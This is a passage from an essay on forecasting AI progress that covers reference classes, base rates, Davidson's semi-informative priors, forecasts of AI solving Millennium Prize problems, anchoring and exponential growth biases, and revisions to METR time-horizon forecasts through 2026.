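The cyclone experiments suggest that a forecaster with no local cases should look for similar ones elsewhere, but any event resembles many others in some way. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case, and its base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. In Sempere's example, someone thinking of founding a startup could look at the success rate of startups, of all new businesses, of their friends' startups, or of their own past projects, and would probably get four different answers.

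### One event, many base rates

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, must decide whether to go. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 people with tuberculosis have moved to Madeira, and 50 of them belong to both groups. All 50 could have benefited, or none of them, without changing either statistic. Probability theory requires John Smith's beliefs to be consistent, but it doesn't determine which group's statistic he should use.

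Philosophers usually raise this reference class problem against frequentists, who define probability as a frequency within a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that it arises for every theory of probability with enough content to guide belief. Subjectivists who accept any consistent set of beliefs avoid the problem, but their theory then offers almost no guidance on what to believe. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as fundamental. For example, John Smith has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his "real" probability. This settles what the numbers mean, but Smith still has to decide which one to act on.

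A common rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer can follow it because it has records on thousands of drivers of the same age in the same town. For an unprecedented event the narrowest class is empty, so the forecaster has to widen it and can do so in many ways. The volcanologists on La Réunion could have used the two eruptions outside the caldera, the 81 inside it, or eruptions in Hawaii and Iceland. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts treat the choice as a statistical one and prefer the class that predicts best after a penalty for complexity. This is sensible when there are enough outcomes to compare the classes' predictions, but for a first occurrence there are not.

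### The outside view

For familiar projects, a roughly suitable class of past cases is often good enough. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that forecasters correct their intuitive predictions with statistics from similar cases. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called this the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, in which a planner thinks through the details of the case at hand. Kahneman's favourite example was a team he belonged to in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

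Kahneman and Tversky's correction amounts to

prediction = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

where ρ is the correlation that the forecaster expects between such estimates and the outcomes. If a planner expects a project to take six months, similar projects took 14 months on average, and ρ is 0.3, the prediction is 14 + 0.3 × (6 − 14) = 11.6 months.

This works because many teams have completed such projects and the same kinds of delay recur, even if nobody can tell which will happen next. The planner can also choose the class before knowing what answer it will give. With an unprecedented event, forecasters have no class average that everyone accepts and no feedback from which to estimate ρ. They also tend to know roughly what each class implies before they choose one, so they can easily pick the one that supports what they already think.

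Counting past cases is only a starting point. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Metaculus forecasters beat Laplace's rule by 1.25 points on the scoring scale across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, and by 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. Their knowledge of each case therefore helped, but less on the AI questions, which Alexander notes may have been harder.

### A Millennium Prize problem within two years

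Suppose that in mid-2025 someone asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem within two years. The most obvious class is the record of the prize itself, in which the only solution in 25 years was Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. At a constant rate of one in 25 years, the chance of another solution within two years is

1 − e^(−2/25) ≈ 0.08

or 8%. A broader class gives nearly the same answer. The research group AI Impacts estimated from a list of notable conjectures that about half are solved within 117 years, which works out at 0.6% a year for each problem and 7% over two years for the six that remained. As an estimate of what human mathematicians would do, 8% was well supported. It was too high as an estimate for AI if people were likely to get there first.

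Another class consists of hard mathematics tests on which AI had improved. By mid-2025 the record on FrontierMath was about 25%. If the odds of solving a problem doubled twice a year after that, the score would reach 84% by mid-2027. The forecaster then has to judge whether a system that good could also solve a problem that no mathematician had solved. If the forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of mastering the benchmark in time, and gives such a system a 50% chance of solving the problem, the answer is 45%. If the second probability is 5%, the answer is 4.5%. The benchmark record supports the 90% but contains no information about the second probability, so the "much faster" answer depends mostly on a guess.

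Past claims of imminent AI breakthroughs give reason to doubt new ones. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and none did in that time. Alexander describes Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Nobody has a complete list of such claims, but if a forecaster collected 30 and found that one had come true on time, the base rate would be about 3%. But people remember bold failures, so a list compiled from memory will contain too many of them.

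Survey results also suggested that mathematics did not belong in this class. Alexander compares surveys from 2016 and 2022 that asked AI researchers about the same 32 milestones. For the typical milestone, the expected date moved three years later, as a sceptic would predict. But the expected date for proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals moved earlier, from 2066 to 2037, as did the date for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, from 2051 to 2027. These were the two largest changes, and a forecaster who put all claims about AI into one class would have missed them.

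Published forecasts were mostly close to the human record. The prediction market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. By August, 18 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also required a peer-reviewed publication. LEAP's experts and Todd gave the lower figures in the table. The last row comes from a Metaculus question on when *anyone* would solve the next problem, listed in November 2025 on a page opened by the user isinlor (2020). The right-hand column gives each forecast as a two-year chance, assuming a constant rate.

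| Event | Forecast | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem before 2030 | 31% | 15% |
| AI does so independently, with peer-reviewed publication, before 2030 | 26.8% | 13% |
| AI solves or substantially assists by the end of 2027 (LEAP experts) | 10% | 8% |
| The same (Todd) | 7% | 6% |
| Anyone solves the next problem | median September 2031 | 21% |

The conversion is crude because a forecaster who expected AI to keep improving would put less of the probability in the first two years. Even so, only the last forecast is well above 8%, and it includes solutions by people. LEAP's other groups, including the 60 superforecasters described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, answered much as its experts did. This agreement offers little reassurance, since we would expect it if everyone had started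 from the same reference class.

### Why the human record stopped applying

AI solved the first problem after about 14 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that some ten thousand agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). The proof covers the versions of the official problem that include a force. The Clay Mathematics Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, calls the hypothesis the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

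One success does not refute a forecast of 8%, but the evidence from less famous problems is much stronger. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier average was therefore less than one a year, and the rate rose nearly seventyfold, which is too large an increase to attribute to luck.

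Counterexamples were a minority of AI's results, which weakens the argument for keeping the old reference class on the grounds that AI was only searching for counterexamples, a narrow kind of work at which computers have always been good. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21%, among 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

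Using the base rate of one in 25 years meant assuming that people of roughly the same ability would put roughly the same effort into the problems each year. That had been true for so long that hardly anyone would have thought to state it. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words, at an estimated retail price of $22 million. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, as many as a mathematician would work in 440 years. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but a record that counts only calendar years can't show a change in how much work is done in each one. The company had started a week earlier because of a false rumour that others had already solved two of the problems, so even a forecaster who understood the technology could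 hardly have predicted the date.

Low cost matters because AI still fails at most of the open problems that people give it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports a higher rate for a smaller collection: AI, alone or with people, had solved ten of 49 open problems by the autumn. With a 6% chance of solving each problem, a mathematician who tried only one would usually fail, but a company that tried 4,000 would solve more than 200. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 for each result.

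Could a forecaster have allowed for this in mid-2025? Anyone could see that computing power was growing and that companies were using it for mathematics. If the forecaster had guessed that AI would multiply the rate of solutions by ten, the two-year chance would have been

1 − e^(−10 × 2/25) ≈ 0.55

or 55%. But no past case showed whether the right multiplier was ten, or one, or a hundred. Informed people went on doubting for some time. Early in 2026 an article in Scientific American still described AI as "nowhere near" solving major open problems. A mid-2025 answer of 15% or 20% would have been defensible, as it gave some weight to the possibility that the old rate no longer applied. An answer of 1% would have required confidence that it did apply, and the benchmark results were already a reason to doubt that.

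### Averaging over several classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes can average them. Tom Davidson did this in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy on semi-informative priors, which are probabilities that use only general facts about how long people have tried to do something and how hard such things tend to be. Davidson wanted to estimate when artificial general intelligence would arrive while leaving aside detailed evidence about AI. The method generalises Laplace's rule. If n trials have failed, the chance that the next succeeds is

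1 / (n + 1/f)

where f is the chance that the first trial would have succeeded. Setting f at one half gives Laplace's rule, which is far too optimistic for ambitious technologies. Over the next m trials, the chance of at least one success is

m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

Davidson estimated f, the probability that the first trial succeeds, from several reference classes, including technologies that a serious field of research was trying to build, developments that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. Counting each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, as one trial, Davidson put f between about one in 1,000 and one in 100, and favoured about one in 300. Other versions counted trials by researchers' time or by computing power. Davidson's weighted average of all these versions gave about an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

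Forecasters can apply the same formula to AI and the Millennium problems as of mid-2025. With a start in 1956 and f at one in 300, the two-year chance is 0.5%. With a start in 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, it is 12.5% if f is one in ten and 25% if f is one half. The plain average of the three is about 13%. Adding two more classes that also give 0.5% lowers the average of all five to 8%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Averaging prevents the answer from depending on a single class, but the forecaster still has to choose the classes and their weights.

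The definition of a trial matters more than the average. Suppose trials are units of effort and the next two years will bring as much effort as all previous years together. Then m equals n, and if both are much larger than 1/f, the formula gives almost 50%. Counting years instead would give a far lower figure. Defining trials by effort is the most useful part of Davidson's method for a fast-growing field, because it replaces the assumption of steady effort with one that the forecaster can compare with data on computing power and staff.

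Averaging cannot include a possibility that nobody has thought of. Sempere suspects that the correct hypothesis about AI is often missing from forecasters' lists, and gives as an example the rise of large language models, which almost nobody foresaw. Giving some weight to "something else" is prudent, but forecasters have no reference class for estimating how much weight to give it or what it would do.

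### What kind of thing AI is

People disagree most sharply about reference classes when they forecast the effects of AI as a whole. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. If AI follows the same pattern, its economic effects will arrive slowly even if the models improve quickly, and institutions will have time to adapt.

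Other writers compare AI with the industrial revolution or the invention of farming. The economist Robin Hanson estimated in 2000 that the world economy had doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 140-fold with industry. A third transition of similar size would make the economy double every one to two weeks. This projection rests on only two transitions and on rough estimates of prehistoric output. Neither transition shows whether there will be a third or whether AI would cause it.

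AI can also be compared with the arrival of a new kind of agent. Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), calls this the second species argument: people control the fate of gorillas because people are more intelligent, so they might lose control to more intelligent machines. This class is even smaller, and developers try to design AI to serve people, whereas evolution did not design humans to serve gorillas. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to conflicting goals, which the other classes leave out because electric motors and steam engines had no goals that could conflict with those of their owners.

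djbinder writes that the mathematical results of 2026 have no precedent in the history of science, then suggests that the closest analogue is what Go players went through after the program AlphaGo beat the best of them. According to djbinder, the analogy fails because Go players can go on competing with one another, while a theorem needs to be proved only once. The comparison is useful for thinking about mathematicians' morale, but of little use for predicting how many theorems they will go on to prove.

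Forecasters often call their favoured comparison "the outside view" and their opponent's an inside view. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"* objected to this habit. The term once meant taking a base rate from a reference class, but people had begun to use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, drawing loose analogies and dismissing ideas that sound strange. Kahneman and Tversky's evidence supports only the original method, and only for cases with a good reference class, but the other methods gain credibility from sharing its name. Kokotajlo recommends naming the specific method instead. This is good advice because it replaces statements like "the outside view says slow" with claims that others can check, such as "AI companies' past deadlines have slipped by half".

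Much of the disagreement shrinks once people specify the question. The history of electricity is relevant to how fast hospitals and factories will change their practices, because it shares the causes of delay, such as retraining and old equipment. It has little bearing on whether a model will solve a mathematical problem, because no organisation has to change first. So far, AI has had small effects on employment and very large ones on mathematics, as we would expect if these questions belong to different reference classes. No reference class shares enough causes with the loss of control over AI systems to give a usable estimate.

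### Policy without a usable reference class

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use a reference class, as insurers do, but nothing in the past is close enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Scores on ordinary questions can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number from someone's intuition is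 not such a reason.

Their premises are largely correct. The Millennium example had better reference classes than extinction does, and estimates based on them still ranged from under 1% to about 50%. But there are several replies to the conclusion that governments should leave such probabilities out of policy.

One reply is that every decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose that a safety measure costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a disaster that would cost L. It is worth its price if the probability of the disaster is greater than

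C / (r × L)

A measure that costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as if the probability were lower, whether or not any official would say so. The statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if they had precise probabilities.

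The reply refutes the view that doing nothing is neutral, but it proves less than its supporters often suppose. The decision shows only whether the government treats the risk as above or below 0.1%, so it can't justify a statement that the risk is 3%. Some decision theorists also reject one or more of Savage's rules, because it can be reasonable to treat a gamble with known odds differently from one with unknown odds.

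This is a reason to use ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a panel will say only that the chance of the $10 trillion disaster is between 0.4% and 3%. The $1 billion measure is worthwhile at every point in that range. A measure with the same effect that costs $100 billion has a threshold of 10%, so it is not worthwhile at any point. If it costs $10 billion, the threshold is 1%, and the range doesn't settle whether it is worthwhile. A range thus settles some decisions and shows which others depend on something the panel doesn't know. However, people also have to choose the ends of the range without a reference class, and an analyst who widens it to 0 to 100% to be safe can no longer use it to rule anything out.

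Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk, such as making society more resilient, and are wary of those that make sense only if the risk is high. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials prepare for plausible and consequential scenarios without first agreeing on their probabilities, as defence planners do for a conflict over Taiwan. This is reasonable, but calling a scenario plausible is itself a rough judgement of probability, and planners with a limited budget have to make it. Sempere also warns that scenario planning may assume, even more strongly than forecasting does, that people know what shape events will take, and may give them no way to notice that all their scenarios are poor.

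The argument about legitimacy is stronger against some policies than others. A ban on training large models would heavily burden people who reject the forecast behind it, and they are entitled to better evidence than a median of opinions. A requirement that developers report serious incidents is much less burdensome, is useful even if the risk of extinction is negligible, and would produce some of the data whose absence caused the dispute. To justify an expensive and restrictive measure, officials would need to explain how the harm would occur and what evidence supports each step, so that critics could dispute the steps as well as the final estimate.

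## Anchoring on the latest episode

Without a usable reference class, a forecaster still has to start from some number, often the latest measurement or the last surprise. They may then under-react, staying near the old rate of change after the rate has risen, or over-react, treating a single jump as the new rate.

### Three biases in the laboratory

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated a related experiment with 36 groups of participants and found a larger effect than that experiment had originally found. Its anchors were true but unhelpful statements, such as that Mount Everest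 is more than 2,000 feet high. Plainly arbitrary anchors, like the number on the wheel, have had weaker and less consistent effects in later studies, especially on what people will pay for goods. AI forecasters mostly start from real measurements, so their situation is closer to the Many Labs experiment, where the evidence for anchoring is stronger.

Expertise offers limited protection against anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to inspect a house and gave them different asking prices. Agents who saw $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The difference between the average valuations was 41% of the difference between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students.

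Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1973 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people heard lists that mixed 19 famous names of one sex with 20 less famous names of the other. Of the 99 who then compared the numbers, 80 thought the sex with the famous names was in the majority. Later studies have mostly reproduced this result. Another result from the same paper, on how often people think letters appear in different positions in words, has less support. Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues found in 1998 that people's estimates followed the real frequencies rather than the ease of thinking of examples, though the estimates were pulled somewhat towards the average.

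People also tend to underestimate the future values of anything that grows by a constant factor, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 in successive years and asked for its value five years later. The index was growing about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer was roughly 22,000. About two-thirds of the participants gave a tenth of that or less. The bias has replicated well in studies of savings and debt, and in 2020 with coronavirus cases. A forecaster who plots the data on a logarithmic scale can avoid most of this bias.

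### After a flood

Insurance purchases after natural disasters show how long a recent event can influence people's decisions. Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell back to its old level within nine years. Communities that had not flooded but watched the same television stations had an increase about a third as large. One flood is usually little guide to the chance of another, so the temporary rise looks more like people remembering the flood and then forgetting it than learning about their risk. The share of insured Californian homeowners with earthquake cover also fell, from about a third in the mid-1990s, after the Northridge earthquake, to about 12% a decade later. That decline is weaker evidence because the policies on offer had also become less generous.

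These insurance buyers are mostly householders, and buying insurance is not the same as stating a probability. Olivier Dessaint and Adrien Matray provide some evidence on professionals. They found that managers of American companies near areas struck by hurricanes held more cash afterwards, although their own risk had not changed, and that the extra cash disappeared over time. The staff at Kīlauea similarly relied on recent eruptions, but their memories made them expect too little.

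Professional economists both under-react and over-react to news. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found that the average of American inflation forecasts moved only about half as far as new information warranted. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues later found that individual forecasters typically moved too far across many economic series. Both can be true because each economist over-reacts to their own news but doesn't know everyone else's, so a panel's average or median can still move too slowly.

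How far someone should move depends on how reliable the old estimate and the new measurement are. In the simplest case,

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

K = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the variance of the error in the old estimate and V₂ the variance of the error in the measurement. If the old estimate is shaky and the measurement precise, K is close to 1. If a stable process has produced one noisy reading, K is close to 0. Cade Massey and George Wu asked people to detect changes in a sequence of coloured balls and found that they adjusted K too little to the circumstances. They over-reacted when the process was stable and the signals were noisy, and under-reacted when the process changed often and the signals were clear. Which of these describes AI is part of what forecasters disagree about.

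### Before and after o3

AI Digest's survey for 2025 ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among respondents who had answered before the announcement.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the earlier median about 30% below the final score of 40.7% and the later median about 10% above it. The 30% must mean percentage points, because a forecast 30% lower in relative terms would have been 28%, a score o3 had not reached. On that reading, the median was about 11% before the o3 announcement and 51% after it. The overall median of 40% looked almost perfect because it combined forecasts that were far too low with others that were somewhat too high.

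The earlier group had not seen o3, so their error was failing to allow for a jump of that kind rather than under-reacting to it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, answered a week before the announcement. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every other benchmark but still missed the largest single jump, which was on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI suspects that the later group over-reacted slightly, but the group did not treat the jump as the new rate of progress. It accepted the new level and expected slower progress from there. When the score moved from 2% to 24%, the odds of solving a problem doubled about four times, almost at once. The later group's forecast of 51% implied fewer than two further doublings in the whole of 2025, whereas the earlier group's 11% had implied about two and a half.

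Part of their error may not be psychological. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's evaluations, which decided the question, gave o3 at most about 18.7%. Applying the same growth in the odds to 18.7% gives about 43%, very close to the outcome. The comparison is also limited because different people answered before and after, and those who waited may have differed in other ways.

Epoch AI's review contains a clearer case of over-reaction, by the analyst who wrote it. In May 2025 the analyst expected the FrontierMath score to pass 50% easily and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The review identifies two mistakes: giving too much weight to o3's sudden gain, and assuming that problems harder for people would also be harder for AI.

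An outdated starting number can produce the same low forecasts as anchoring. The survey told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 35%. Its organisers did not know that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45%. Respondents' median forecast was 62%, which triples the odds from the 35% they were given. Tripling the odds from 45% gives about 71%, which would have removed nearly half of the 20-point error. These respondents may have adjusted by a sensible amount from an outdated number, and better information would have helped them more than a warning about bias.

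### A panel that answered twice

LEAP provides a better comparison because it asked the same people the same question twice, in the summer of 2025 and in the spring of 2026. The question was how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average forecasts from people who answered both times:

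| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. The 74% can include people who changed their answers substantially, because one level is the distance between credit cards and electricity, and someone who moved by 0.9 counts as having stayed. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

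The 11% who made large downward revisions are harder to explain, because benchmarks had improved quickly in those nine months. They were almost as numerous as the people who made large upward ones. Some will have had reasons, but others probably forgot their first answer and gave a different one even though their beliefs had barely changed. If such random variation is as likely to lower an answer as to raise it, it could also account for most of the large increases.

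We can't tell from these figures whether the panel revised its forecasts too little. Nobody knows how important AI will be in 2040, and many panellists may already have expected fast progress on benchmarks. They also answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, so their answers don't reflect any reaction to that.

The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened in April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. That implies 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the doubling time, from March 2025. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-estimate on a larger set of tasks, had appeared in January, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported that it confirmed a faster trend since 2024. A tenfold increase each year means a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow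 from 1.5 hours in April to about 7.6 hours by December.

The experts may not have used the old rate deliberately. Their answer to another question suggests that many were not extrapolating a rate at all. Their median forecast for when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours in April would reach eight hours in September 2027, and a straight line from 1.5 hours in April through their own forecast of 3.4 hours in December would reach it in September 2028. Exponential growth bias can explain a forecast as late as September 2028, but not 2030. The experts must have expected progress to slow down, or have thought about the date without checking it against their December forecast. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which matches a straight line through their figures, and the public said 2037.

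### How a small error in the rate grows

If a quantity starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a modest error in it becomes a large error in the forecast time horizon, and the error grows with the length of the forecast. In March 2025, METR estimated the time horizon for 50% reliability, rather than 80%, at just under an hour, and the table starts from one hour.

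| Doubling time | After 20 months | After 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | 52 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours | 256 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | 2,212 hours |

Someone who thinks the doubling time is 4 months when it is really 3.6 is off by about a tenth, but their forecast will be too low by a third after 20 months and by more than half after 40. After 40 months, the old rate gives a long working week, while the fast rate gives more than a working year.

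Twenty months after March 2025, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in that time takes a doubling every 4.2 months, which is much closer to the fast rate than to the old one. The comparison is rough, because the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR needed longer tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the earlier set, as it had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

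The level of the time horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, all the horizons double and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test.

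Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this easier range by March 2025, so it can't explain the fast growth since then, but it may have made earlier improvement look faster than it was.

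Todd often placed forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one. For the time horizon, "halfway" is ambiguous by about a factor of two, depending on what is averaged. Averaging the two doubling times gives 5.3 months and a forecast of 14 hours. Averaging the growth rates, which is the same as taking the midpoint on a logarithmic chart, gives 18 hours. Averaging the two final levels gives 27 hours, which matches METR's figure by coincidence.

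### Treating the jump as the new rate

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are an unusually clear record of a large revision after one result. In January, the longest measured 50% time horizon was just under five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of about 40. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

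By November METR's figure was 27 hours. On that measure, the January forecast looks better than the March one, though six weeks of the year remained and the new tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind.

The 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it gets limited weight under the formula for K. Suppose a forecaster had expected a new model in February to reach 7 hours and thought that figure was probably right to within a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, K is about 0.28, which makes the revised estimate about 8 hours. Cotra knew the 12-hour estimate was noisy and also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and AI agents had written a browser and a C compiler. These were good reasons to raise the forecast, but they concern particular kinds of software work and are hard to convert into a number of hours.

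Forecasters who expect acceleration can also predict too much progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI improving faster and faster as it took over AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario was still closer than most forecasts, which predicted too little progress.

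The group's reaction to a later report is harder to judge. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. The largest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance.

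Going from 4% to even odds requires evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's estimate ranged widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it was strong enough. But a result that was so unlikely under the model is also a reason to distrust the model, and the forecasters were right to look for what was wrong with it. It is too early to call the revision an over-reaction.

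Benchmark trends may also overstate progress outside the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks and methods differ, so the ratios do not measure forecasters' error, but they suggest that a forecaster can predict METR's trend correctly and still badly misjudge what AI will do in an office.

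### When staying near the old trend is right

An unusually fast stretch of progress is often partly luck, so slower progress tends to follow. Forecasters in early 2025 had good reason to allow for this, because METR's first report, which suggested that time horizons might be doubling every three to five months, based that estimate on only six models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Extending the 135-day rate from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have given 23 hours by November 2026, close to what METR reported. Extending the 2024 rate would have given about 10 hours, and forecasters could not tell from the data which rate to use.

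There was also a specific reason to expect a slowdown. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, but the argument was sound enough that a careful forecaster would have given it some weight.

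Suppose that in March 2025 a forecaster thought the old rate and the faster one equally likely to hold. Their forecast for November 2026 should then have had two peaks, near 7 hours and near 47. If they had to give one number, 18 hours would be a fair compromise, but it would likely be wrong by a factor of about 2.6 whichever rate held. That error would not be evidence of bias, but a 90% interval of 15 to 21 hours would be, because it leaves out both of the outcomes the forecaster thought most likely.

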